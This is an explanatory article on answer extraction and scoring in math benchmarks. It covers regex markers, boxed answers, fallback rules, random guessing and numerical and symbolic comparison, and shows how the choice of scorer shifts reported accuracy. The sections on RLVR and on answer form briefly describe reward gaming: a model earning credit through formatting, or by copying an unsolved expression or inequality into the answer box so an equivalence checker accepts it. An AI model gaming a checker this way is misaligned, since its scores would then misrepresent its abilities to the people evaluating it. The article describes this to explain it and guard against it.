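# Answer extraction from step-by-step solutions on math benchmarks: answer markers, format sensitivity and the reliability of reported accuracy

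## From a written solution to an accuracy figure

Answer extraction is the step in automatic grading where a program finds the final answer in a language model's response. It matters most on mathematics benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare models. A response usually contains a paragraph or more of working, while the answer key holds a single number, formula or letter. After extracting the answer, the program decides whether it agrees with the key. The accuracy reported in papers and model announcements is the share of problems on which the two agree. That figure depends partly on the program. *Skywork-Math* (2024), a study of training data for mathematical models, found differences of up to 5% on one benchmark between evaluation frameworks with different extraction rules.

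### Step-by-step solutions

Models write out their working because it usually helps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the practice its common name, a chain of thought being the series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. They elicited these steps by including a few worked examples in the prompt (the model's input text). With eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached the highest accuracy reported at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

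Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Their 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on full solutions, but only 5.2% after training on final answers alone. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, however, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that their models did worse when they wrote out a solution first than when they answered immediately, though those models solved at most 6.9% of the problems.

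If the question is "What is 48 + 24?" and the whole output is "72", one line of code can compare it with the answer key. A worked solution to a word problem with the same answer might contain 48, 2, 24, 48, 24 and 72, perhaps followed by a sentence that checks the result using more numbers. A program needs a rule to tell which of these is the answer. Usually the rule relies on an answer marker, a string such as `####`, `\boxed{}` or "The answer is" that shows where the final answer is. Different datasets use different markers.

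### Three datasets and their answer formats

GSM8K stands for Grade School Math 8K. People, not programs, wrote its 8,500 or so problems, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*, which describes the data on the site that hosts it, counts 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. One problem says that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. The reference solution works this out in two lines and then ends with a line of its own:

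`#### 72`

GSM8K's answers are integers, which makes them fairly easy to extract and check, but the answer key has some errors. When contractors re-solved a sample of the finished problems, they still disagreed on 1.7%, which Cobbe and colleagues estimate is the share with serious errors or ambiguities.

MATH is a harder benchmark, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The reference solutions are written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, with the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a frame around its contents. The answer may be a formula or a pair of square roots, and the same value can be written in many ways. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore set formatting rules for the reference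 answers. For instance, probabilities are written as simplified fractions, and polynomials from the highest power down.

Most current work uses a subset, MATH-500, which came about almost by accident. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, needed more problems to train on, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set and tested on the remaining 500, which they had picked uniformly at random. One of the 500 gives a right triangle with sin *D* = 0.7 and a side of length 7 opposite *D*, and asks for the side *DE*. The hypotenuse must be 10, so *DE* is the square root of 100 − 49, and the reference solution ends with

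`\boxed{\sqrt{51}}`

The subset contains more hard problems than easy ones. EvalScope's *MATH-500*, a page in the manual of an evaluation framework, lists 43 problems at the lowest difficulty level and 134 at the highest.

AQuA-RAT (Algebra Question Answering with Rationales) is the oldest of the three, and it is multiple choice. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, started from 34,202 problems of the kind found in the GMAT and GRE admission tests and paid crowd workers to write about 70,000 more. Each item has a question, five options from A to E, a written solution (the rationale) and the letter of the correct option. The paper gives 250 test items, but the released file has 254, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AQUA-RAT*, and 254 is the number that later studies use. In one item a grocery sells bags of ice for $1.25 each at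 a 20% profit, and the question is how much profit 500 bags bring. The rationale arrives at 125, which is the first option, and the key is simply

`A`

Here the answer key has its own field, so reading it requires no marker. A model's response is harder to read because it may give only the option's letter or only its value. Even the reference rationales vary in style. Of the three that Ling and colleagues print as examples, one ends with "Answer is C", another with "answer:B", and the third with *x*/*y* = 3/2. Cobbe and colleagues criticized poor quality control in these written solutions and said too many problems were built on the same template.

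### The scoring pipeline

To calculate an accuracy figure, evaluators prompt a model with each problem, extract an answer from the text it generates, normalize that answer, compare it with the answer key and count the matches. One GSM8K test problem illustrates all of these steps. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses three of them and then another four, and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to find how many dollars she makes per day, and the correct answer is 18.

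The first step is the prompt, which in the default set-up in EvalScope's *GSM8K* consists of four solved examples, Janet's problem, and a request to reason step by step and put the final answer within `\boxed{}`. The box is MATH's convention, not GSM8K's, but mixing the two does no harm as long as the program that reads the response looks for the box and the program that reads the key looks for `####`. A prompt can also set the format through examples alone. In *Can Separators Improve Chain-of-Thought Prompting?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the worked examples end with sentences like "The answer is 33", which the model is meant to imitate.

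Suppose the model then writes that Janet has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left to sell and, at $2 each, makes `\boxed{\$18}` a day. Evaluators set a generation cap, which limits the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one response, and a response that hits the cap before reaching the box contains no marked answer. Many recent models also produce a long block of preliminary reasoning before the solution. The scoring program in Liquid AI's *MATH-500* deletes that block before doing anything else.

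The extractor, a rule or program, then picks the final answer out of the text. In Janet's case it returns the contents of the box, `\$18`. The answer key must also be extracted, because GSM8K stores it at the end of a full solution. Oumi, a library for training models, uses a short search pattern to find the four hash signs, keeps the number after them and deletes any commas, so 1,200 becomes 1200.

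Normalization rewrites the extracted answer and the key in a standard form. For example, removing the dollar sign turns `\$18` into `18`. MATH answers need much more normalization; Hendrycks and colleagues ignore spaces, accept an answer with or without its units, and treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. The comparison rule then determines whether the extracted answer equals the key, either by checking that the strings match character for character or by testing whether they are mathematically equivalent. Liquid AI checks for an exact match first and tests for equivalence if that fails. In the Janet problem, 18 matches 18, so the response is marked correct. A scorer consists of an extractor and a comparison rule, including normalization.

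The count at the end is an average. If *yᵢ* is the model's *i*-th response, *kᵢ* the matching key, *E* the extractor and *C* a comparison rule that returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, then over *N* responses

accuracy = (1/*N*) · Σ *C*(*E*(*yᵢ*), *kᵢ*)

Nothing in this formula refers directly to whether the model solved the problem. It refers only to what the extractor returned.

*N* may exceed the number of problems. For example, Liquid AI has a model answer each of the 500 problems five times and divides the number of correct responses by 2,500. With one response per problem, each problem accounts for 0.08 percentage points of accuracy on GSM8K, 0.2 on MATH-500 and 0.39 on AQuA-RAT. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 60% to 63% is three percentage points but a 5% relative improvement. Papers do not always distinguish between the two.

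The natural standard for judging a scorer is the committed answer, which is what a careful reader would take as the response's final answer, wherever it appears in the text. If the model had ended with "so she earns 18 dollars a day" and drawn no box, its committed answer would still be 18. A scorer that accepts only boxed answers would find nothing and mark the response wrong, which is a case of missed credit. The opposite error, false credit, occurs when the scorer marks a wrong committed answer right, for example because it extracted a different number that happened to equal the key.

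### When the scorer also trains the model

Much current research uses scorers both to grade models and to guide their training, so a scorer's mistakes can affect what a model learns as well as its published accuracy. Training starts from a base model, which here means any model that is then trained further. Elsewhere, the term often refers only to a model that has been trained on raw text but not yet taught to follow instructions. A claimed gain in reasoning is typically the trained model's accuracy minus its base model's.

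The training method behind many such claims is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In older versions, a second model trained on human preferences supplied the reward. *ASTERISM* (2026) explains that RLVR replaces this second model with a rule that checks the final answer. It adds that the name comes from the Tülu 3 project and that the method was used at large scale to train DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two Chinese reasoning models. In a common variant called GRPO, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, a scorer marks each one, and training shifts the model towards those that did better than the rest of the group.

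Much of the appeal is that the marking needs no human labour. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that the same checkers that assign these rewards also produce the reported accuracies on MATH and GSM8K. If a checker rejects a correct solution because the box is missing, training discourages that solution and encourages use of the box. A model can therefore earn more reward either by solving more problems or by writing its answers in a format the extractor can parse, and both raise its accuracy. The format gain is the part of the increase that comes from formatting.

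### The benchmarks in late 2026

GSM8K and MATH-500 are now too easy to distinguish the strongest models. In 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to each of several university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. On the MATH-500 subset, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 99.4% and its o3 at 99.2% in its *MATH-500 Benchmark* ranking, a difference of one problem in 500. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones do not head the list because the company has stopped using the test. It dropped MATH-500 from its main index in August 2025, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and has since retired it from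 active reporting.

Researchers call a benchmark in this condition saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use the term when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as saturated and describes it as a "historical baseline". An estimated 1.7% of GSM8K's problems have faults, so the last point or two of accuracy may depend more on the answer key than on the model.

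These datasets are still useful for small models, which get enough of the problems wrong for an improvement to show. The problems are also plentiful, and a program can check the answers. *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) trains open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and uses both GSM8K and MATH-500. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (October 2026) trains on the GSM8K training problems and 4,000 from MATH, then tests on the GSM8K test set and MATH-500. AQuA-RAT appears more often in studies of prompting, such as the one by Park and colleagues.

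Reported gains are often a few percentage points. *TREK* (2026) compares plain GRPO with a method that first has the model learn from a stronger model's correct solutions. On MATH-500, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scores 76.2% after plain GRPO and 79.6% with the new method, a difference of 17 problems in 500. At 14 billion parameters the scores are 89.5% and 92.7%, and the paper describes the test as nearly saturated at that size.

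When margins are this small, the starting score matters as much as the final one. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) trains two small Qwen models on GSM8K. Before training, they scored 65.2% and 84.6% on 500 test problems. The paper subtracts 1.5 points from each score "to account for prompt-format sensitivity", reports 63.7% and 83.1%, and describes the adjustment as conservative. This does not seem conservative, since any gain measured from the lowered score is 1.5 points larger.

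## How extraction and comparison rules work, and how they fail

The GSM8K scorer in XTuner, a library for training language models, is a few dozen lines long, and the one in Oumi is almost identical. Both offer a strict method, which looks for GSM8K's own answer marker, and a flexible method, which needs no marker.

### The number after ####

The strict method searches the response for a regular expression, which is a pattern that defines what text counts as a match:

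`#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`

The extraction pattern matches four hash signs, a space, an optional minus sign, and then one or more digits, full stops or commas. The program keeps the text matched by the parenthesised part of the pattern, using the last match if there are several. It then deletes commas and dollar signs and gives credit only if the result is identical to the answer key.

A response ending in `#### 72` passes. `####72` fails because the space is missing, and `#### **72**` fails because the number is in bold. `#### 72.` also fails. The pattern allows full stops to read decimals, so it also captures the one that ends the sentence, and `72.` is not the same string as `72`.

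The code deletes dollar signs from the captured text, but the pattern can't capture a dollar sign, so a response ending in `#### $18` yields no answer. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) ran into this problem in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to put its answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems after `####`. The model wrote a number there in 1,259 responses, but their extractor read only 1,109 of them because a currency sign came before the number in the other 150.

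XTuner also searches only the last 300 characters of the response, a limit Oumi doesn't have. According to a comment in the code, regular expressions can be slow on very long strings, the answer is usually at the end, and 300 characters is a safe approximation of 300 tokens. But an English token averages about four characters, so the window is closer to 75 tokens. If a model states its answer and then checks it in a long paragraph, the marker falls outside the window.

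The limit may not matter much on GSM8K. When Chang and colleagues removed it from their training scorer and rescored 7,914 saved responses, no verdict changed. But those responses were capped at 640 tokens, and the results could differ for long solutions to competition problems.

### The last number in the text

The flexible method takes the last number in the response. It extracts 18 from an unmarked ending such as "so she earns 18 dollars a day".

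The last-number rule can fail when a response continues after its answer. Chang and colleagues found responses that stated the correct answer and then repeated a quantity from the question, which the rule extracted instead. The rule can also give false credit. On another problem, a response ended in an expression the model had not finished working out, and the last constant in it happened to equal the correct answer.

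XTuner's version is supposed to be lenient, but it has further problems that make it reject some correct answers. It uses the same pattern without the hash signs, so it matches any run of digits, full stops and commas, including ordinary punctuation. From "She makes 18." it extracts `18.`, which does not equal `18`. The code skips a match that is only a full stop but not one that is only a comma, so it extracts a comma from "She makes 18 dollars, as required". It also doesn't delete the comma in `1,200`, which therefore fails against a key of `1200`. Oumi has the same code.

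Deleting commas first and requiring the match to end in a digit would fix all three problems. This works for GSM8K, where answers are integers, but on MATH, deleting commas would turn the coordinates (3,4) into 34.

### Phrases and boxes

When the worked examples in a prompt end with "The answer is 33", the natural rule is to find "The answer is" in the response and keep what follows. Deciding where the answer ends is harder. Stopping at the first full stop turns "The answer is 0.5" into 0. Keeping the rest of the line includes any remark the model adds there, and keeping only the next number turns 3 + 4*i* into 3.

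A longer phrase makes the end of the answer clear, but the model has to reproduce it. Until February 2025, the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, tested them on the hardest MATH problems and required the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", which five examples in the prompt demonstrated. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists responses in which the extractor found no answer because the model used other words. One ended "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars", and another gave the sum of an infinite series as 7/9 in an ordinary sentence.

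A box has a definite end, but finding it takes some care because LaTeX answers can contain braces of their own. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* shows the usual algorithm, which finds the last `\boxed{` in the response and reads to the right, adding one to a counter at each opening brace and subtracting one at each closing brace. The box ends where the counter returns to zero. For `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. If the counter never returns to zero, perhaps because the response hit the generation cap inside the box, the function returns nothing.

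A shortcut for extracting boxed answers is a regular expression that stops at the first closing brace, as in Hazy Research's *helpers*, part of a Stanford group's evaluation code. From `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, it keeps only `\frac{1`. This can cause a correct response to be marked wrong. It can also cause a wrong response to be marked correct. If the answer key goes through the same function in its boxed form, 1/2 and 1/3 both become `\frac{1`, and the scorer treats them as equal.

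Programs also differ on which box to read. AG2's *math utils* documents the function MATH's creators published, which takes the last `\boxed{}` and also accepts `\fbox{}`. But *math_utils.py*, a scoring file on Hugging Face's site, reads the last box in the key and the first box in the response. The first box may hold an intermediate result, or it may be empty if the model quotes its instructions before starting. Chang and colleagues also read the first box when they evaluated GSM8K. One of their trained models put a number in a box in 1,316 of 1,319 responses, but the extractor got a number from only 1,256. They attributed the difference to empty boxes earlier in the text.

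A simple rule that takes the last box fails when a question has two solutions and the model boxes each one separately, because it returns only the second.

### Ordered fallbacks

Since each rule misses some answers, many extractors try several in order and use the first that finds one. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, used four rules on GSM8K, in this order: a number after `####`, a number in a box, a number after "the answer is", and the last number in the text. They generated 64 responses to each test problem and recorded which rule supplied the answer.

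Every model was prompted to write its answer after `####`. Tülu-3-8B, which was trained with RLVR, did so in 99.9% of its responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used `####` in 84.9% and a box in 14.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used `####` in only 1.6%, so 22.0% of its answers were extracted from the phrase "the answer is" and 76.3% by taking the last number. Extracting only answers after `####` would have given Llama a score of about 1% instead of 78%.

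Llama's answers were correct 83.4% of the time when the phrase rule extracted them and 76.5% when the last-number rule did. The phrase rule may be more accurate, but the two rules handled different responses, and those that reached the last-number rule may have been worse to begin with.

The order of the rules matters when a response contains two different answers. In one response that Chang and colleagues describe, the model correctly calculated that 1 − 2 + … + 99 − 100 is −50 and boxed that answer, but then ended with `#### 50`. An extractor marks this wrong if it looks for the hash signs first and right if it looks for the box first. Another response boxed 6 + 9*i* and then wrote `#### 69`. The model had been trained on GSM8K, where every answer is an integer, but these problems came from MATH-500. In 67 of its 500 responses, it boxed the right value and wrote a wrong one after the hash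 signs. It isn't obvious which of the two is the model's final answer, and Chang and colleagues leave such conflicts unresolved when human readers judge them.

### Extraction rate and accuracy

If a response counts as wrong whenever the extractor finds nothing, then

accuracy = extraction rate × correctness among extracted answers

For Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K responses with the unreadable dollar signs, the extraction rate was 1,109/1,319, or 84.1%. Of the 1,109 extracted answers, 1,025 (92.4%) were correct. Multiplying the two percentages gives the reported accuracy of 77.7%.

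The formula is useful for comparing models that follow instructions to different degrees. Qian and He tested the same three models on 1,000 MATH problems and accepted only boxed answers. Llama scored 47.0% and Tülu 65.8%, a difference of almost 19 points. But 27.7% of Llama's responses had no box, compared with 4.9% of Tülu's. Of the answers the extractor found, Llama got 65% right and Tülu 69%.

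The formula splits a score into two parts but doesn't show the cause of either, so Llama would not necessarily have scored 65% if it had always boxed its answer. The responses without a box could include failed attempts at the hardest problems, or solutions that reached the 1,024-token cap.

Qian and He say that most failures on MATH come from missing boxes rather than errors in parsing the formulas. Missing boxes were more common than parsing errors, which were below 0.1% for every model. For Tülu and Qwen, however, wrong answers were far more common than missing boxes.

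### Letters and random guesses

Multiple choice looks easier because the answer is a single letter. The trouble is that letters occur everywhere in English text.

An early solution was to prompt the model a second time. Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), first had the model reason step by step, then fed the reasoning back to it followed by "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model continued the sentence, and the program took the first option letter in the continuation. This requires a second call to the model for each problem, and the second answer may not agree with the reasoning.

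Most later scorers search the original response. inclusionAI, which develops the reinforcement-learning library AReaL, has a function for five-option questions that converts the text to capitals and keeps the last A, B, C, D or E that stands alone as a word. The conversion lets it read "(c)" as C, but it also turns the article "a" into option A. In the AQuA-RAT problem about bags of ice, the correct option is A. If the function received "The profit is $150, or 30 cents a bag", it would return A, and a wrong answer would get credit. It would also find a D in "I'd". Such errors are less likely if an earlier rule has already cut the text down to a few characters.

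Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the manual for a widely used scoring library, advises against combining the library's letter search with its other extraction modes, because the search often picks up a stray A, B, C or D.

Some scorers pick an option at random when every rule fails. The standard code for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options, does this after trying three rules in order (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026, *ABCD*). It looks for "answer is" and a letter from A to J, then for "Answer:" and a letter, then for the last capital from A to J that stands alone. The third rule can read the pronoun "I" as option I.

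A random guess raises the score. Suppose that the extraction rate is 0.8 and that 90% of the extracted answers are correct. If the other responses count as wrong, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If the scorer guesses among five options instead, it gets a fifth of them right:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 76%

The additional four points come from the scorer's guesses, not the model's answers. The gain is largest for models that don't follow the requested format, and would be ten points at an extraction rate of 0.5. Guessing also makes the score noisier. At an extraction rate of 0.8, the scorer would guess on about 51 of AQuA-RAT's 254 test items, and repeating the guesses on the same responses would typically shift the score by about one point.

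How often a scorer has to guess depends on the rules it tries first. Nowak and colleagues changed the MMLU-Pro rules to extract the full text of an option, and used the last sentence of the response as their final rule before guessing. Across 13 models, they needed a random guess only once. For most models, the first rule was enough in over 95% of responses. For one DeepSeek model it worked in only 73%, mainly because the model's text was missing spaces, and the last-sentence rule was needed for another 17%.

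Their own method lists the options with dashes instead of letters and prompts the model to repeat the correct one in full. A small language model then converts the response and each option into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the scorer picks the option closest to the response. This seems sensible for options written in words, but the options in AQuA-RAT are mostly numbers, and it's less clear that such a model would reliably tell 125 from 150.

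### Comparing the extracted answer with the key

The simplest comparison rule is an exact string match, which XTuner uses. It almost never accepts a wrong value, but it rejects 12.0 when the reference answer is 12.

Many scorers therefore normalize the answers first. The function in *math_utils.py* cleans up both strings and then requires an exact match. If both strings are missing, it prints a warning and returns "true". A scorer that called it without first checking for missing strings would give credit for a response with no answer whenever it had also failed to read the answer key.

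inclusionAI has a long list of words to treat as units and remove. Besides "kg", "cm" and "litre", it contains "apple", "increase", "decrease", "more" and "less". Someone probably added these after seeing particular correct answers fail. But once the program has removed them, a 20% increase and a 20% decrease are the same answer. The list also includes single letters such as "m", "g" and "d", which are units in a word problem and could be variables in an algebra problem.

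The next option is to convert both answers to numbers and accept a small difference, called the tolerance. Chang and colleagues allow a difference of 0.001 on GSM8K. The defaults in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the manual for another scorer, are far stricter, with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹, which grows with the size of the numbers, and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸. If the key is 1/3 and the model writes 0.333, the difference is about 0.0003, which is within the first tolerance but not the second. Either choice is defensible, since a problem may or may not allow rounding.

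Many MATH answers aren't numbers, so a scorer needs algebra to compare them. Math-Verify first extracts an answer by trying patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, Math-Verify starts with the last match. It keeps the first candidate it can convert into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. It also repairs common LaTeX mistakes, removes units, and reduces *x* = 1 to 1.

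It then compares the expression with the key in several ways. It checks whether the strings are identical, and whether the expressions have the same structure apart from the order of terms, as with *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*. For numerical expressions, it checks whether the values agree to a specified precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero. It has separate procedures for sets, intervals and matrices, which allow {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} to match {1, 2, 3, 4}.

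The old leaderboard scorer also used SymPy but could not do much of this. Hugging Face reports that it rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and *k* = 1 for 1, and that it read the equation 2*x* + 4*y* + *z* − 19 = 0 as 0. Chang and colleagues found that Math-Verify also makes mistakes, such as extracting 3 from responses whose final answer was −3.5. Its results may also depend on the version, since version 0.8.0 changed how it handles boxes with units or percentages and responses with several boxes, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. Some evaluators instead use a language model as the judge, which makes errors of its own.

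### When the form is part of the answer

A checker that tests only for mathematical equivalence can accept answers that don't do what the problem asks. If a problem says to factor *x*² − 5*x* + 6, the answer is (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), but the original expression is equivalent, so a model could copy it into the answer box and be marked correct. Similarly, if a problem asks for 48 + 24, a box containing "48 + 24" has the right value. In the MATH-500 triangle problem, √(100 − 49) equals the key, √51, but most teachers would want the subtraction done.

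Math-Verify guards against one case of this. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the key is the inequality 1 < *x* < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the key is the interval. Hugging Face explains that a model asked to solve an inequality might otherwise learn to repeat the inequality to get the reward. A user who passes the key and the response in the wrong order would therefore get some wrong verdicts.

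That exception covers inequalities only. Factoring, simplifying and rationalizing a denominator raise the same problem, and a general equivalence test can't determine which one a question requires. An exact string match against a key in the required form would reject the copied polynomial, but it would also reject (*x* − 3)(*x* − 2), which is correct. It is probably better to store the required form with each problem and check it separately. This hardly matters for most GSM8K problems, because extractors that accept only a plain number never pass an unfinished sum to the comparison step.

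Hugging Face recommends stricter Math-Verify settings for training than for testing. The stricter settings disable the repair of malformed LaTeX, so a model earns the reward only for a valid formula. Math-Verify results in two papers can therefore come from different scorers.

### One response under seven extractors

Suppose the key is `\frac{1}{2}` and a response ends with this line:

The answer is 0.5. Check: 2 × 0.5 = 1

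A careful reader would take 0.5 as the committed answer, which is correct. The table shows how different scorers would grade the response, assuming that it has no numbers outside the line and that the last-number rule uses the tighter pattern.

| Extractor | Extracted answer | Exact string match | Numerical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number after `####` | none | wrong | wrong |
| Last `\boxed{}` | none | wrong | wrong |
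| Last number | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| "The answer is", then the next number | 0.5 | wrong | right |
| "The answer is", then the rest of the line | 0.5. Check: 2 × 0.5 = 1 | wrong | wrong |
| `####`, then last number | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| `####`, box, phrase, then last number | 0.5 | wrong | right |

The first two extractors fail because the model didn't use their markers. The last-number rule and the two-step fallback fail because the check comes after the answer. The two phrase rules find the same phrase but stop in different places. Limiting the search to the last 300 characters changes nothing here, though it would if the check were a few sentences longer.

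Only two of the extractors recover 0.5, and even then an exact match fails because the answer key is a LaTeX fraction. Numerical comparison accepts 0.5, and so would symbolic equivalence or the normalization that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

If the answer key were 1 instead, the same response's committed answer of 0.5 would be wrong, but the last-number rule would extract 1 and mark the response correct.

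### False credit and missed credit

These two kinds of error account for the whole difference between a measured score and the score that a careful reader would give. Every response falls into one of four groups, according to whether its committed answer is correct and whether the scorer marks it right. The scorer's total consists of correct answers that it accepted plus wrong answers that it accepted. The reader's total consists of correct answers that the scorer accepted plus correct answers that it rejected. Subtracting one total from the other gives

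measured accuracy = committed-answer accuracy + false credit − missed credit

Both errors here are shares of all responses. Chang and colleagues use the same identity and call false credit minus missed credit the scorer's net bias. If 700 of 1,000 responses commit to the correct answer, and the scorer wrongly accepts 30 of the other 300 and wrongly rejects 80 of the 700, measured accuracy is 70% + 3% − 8% = 65%.

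When the extractor finds no answer, the model loses credit it deserved only if its response had settled on the correct answer. A low extraction rate therefore doesn't by itself show how much credit a model has lost, and someone has to read the responses to find out.

The errors can also cancel out. A scorer that wrongly accepts 50 of those 1,000 responses and wrongly rejects 50 others gives the same 70% accuracy as the reader, even though it scores one response in ten incorrectly. That may be tolerable for a leaderboard, but in RLVR all 100 mistakes would feed into training.

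## Scoring the same outputs with different rules

To isolate the effect of a scorer, researchers can have a model answer every problem once, save the responses (called frozen outputs), and grade them several times with different rules. Because the text is identical each time, any difference between the scores comes from the scorer, not from the prompt or from chance in what the model wrote.

When two scorers grade the same responses, the committed-answer accuracy is the same for both, so the gap between their scores equals the difference in their net bias (false credit minus missed credit). The gap alone doesn't show which scorer is right.

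The gap between two scorers' results puts a lower limit on their errors, because when they disagree about a response, one of them is wrong. If their scores differ by 20 percentage points, they disagree on at least 20% of the responses, so the less accurate scorer misgrades at least 10%.

### Three extractors on GSM8K

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answer the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The model always chose its most likely next token and could generate at most 512 tokens per problem. Verma then ran three answer extractors on the same saved outputs.

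| Extractor | Correct responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Loose phrase rule | 720 | 54.59% |

The first two differ by 33 responses. Verma inspected the outputs and found that some continued after the marker or gave their final value later, where only the last-number rule picked it up. But the 33 is a net figure, so the marker rule may have done better on some other responses.

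The loose rule looks for "answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign near the end, and takes the last number only if none of these patterns matches. Verma reports that the patterns sometimes matched intermediate arithmetic. The book describes the rules in words and doesn't include the code, so the details are uncertain, but the problem about Janet's ducks shows how this can happen. Suppose a response ends like this:

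16 − 3 − 4 = 9
9 × 2 = 18
`#### 18`

If the equals pattern accepts any number at the end of a line and the program keeps the first match, it returns 9, the number of eggs left to sell. The other two extractors return 18. Matching an answer phrase can also produce the wrong number. A rule that keeps the next number after the phrase would extract 7 from "The answer is what remains after taking 7 from 16".

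The loose rule takes the last number when none of its patterns match, so it can score a response differently from the last-number rule only when a pattern matched. The patterns therefore led the loose rule to mark wrong at least 472 responses that the last-number rule would have marked right. An evaluator who checked only the extraction rate would probably have missed these errors, since nearly every GSM8K response contains a number.

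Verma avoids calling any of the three rules the best. The marker rule's score isn't very stable. In an experiment on response length, Verma reports a "strict" accuracy of 92.04% for the same model at the same 512-token cap, about four points above the 87.87% in this comparison. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt or the exact meaning of "strict".

### A requested line and a habitual box

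The gaps on MATH-500 can be much larger. Zhou (2026), in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, started from two scorers that disagreed by about 20 points on the same responses and looked for the cause of the gap. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had each answered the 500 problems eight times. Both were the released versions, already trained to write long reasoning before a solution. Zhou calls them "base" models, meaning only that Zhou hadn't yet trained them further.

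The prompt included an instruction to put the answer on the last line, after "Answer:". This instruction comes with DAPO-Math, a set of training problems whose scorer checks for exactly that line. But Qwen3 had been trained to end solutions with `\boxed{}`, so the models sometimes wrote a box and then the requested line, and often wrote only the box.

Zhou graded the responses with three scorers. The first, which comes with DAPO-Math, searches the last 300 characters for "Answer:", normalizes what follows, and requires an exact string match with the key. The second does the same but looks for a box if it finds no "Answer:" line. The third is Math-Verify with its default settings. Besides MATH-500, Zhou used the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students.

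| Model | Benchmark | "Answer:" line only | "Answer:" line, then box | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

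Changing the scorer raises the number of Qwen3-8B responses marked correct on MATH-500 from 742 to 3,854 out of 4,000. The first 59.6 percentage points of that increase come from whether the scorer looks for a box, which is the only difference between the first two scorers. According to Zhou, the commonly reported baselines of 70% to 80% for these models come from scorers like the second. Someone comparing published figures could therefore find 78% in one place and 96% in another for the same model.

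Which model scores higher also depends on the scorer. The 14-billion-parameter model leads by 16.5 points under the first scorer but trails by 6.4 under the second and by 1.8 under Math-Verify.

No fixed correction would repair a score from the first scorer, either. For the larger model, its score is 37% of Math-Verify's on MATH-500 but less than 3% of Math-Verify's on AIME 2024. The loss depends on how often the model writes the requested line, which evidently varies with the problems.

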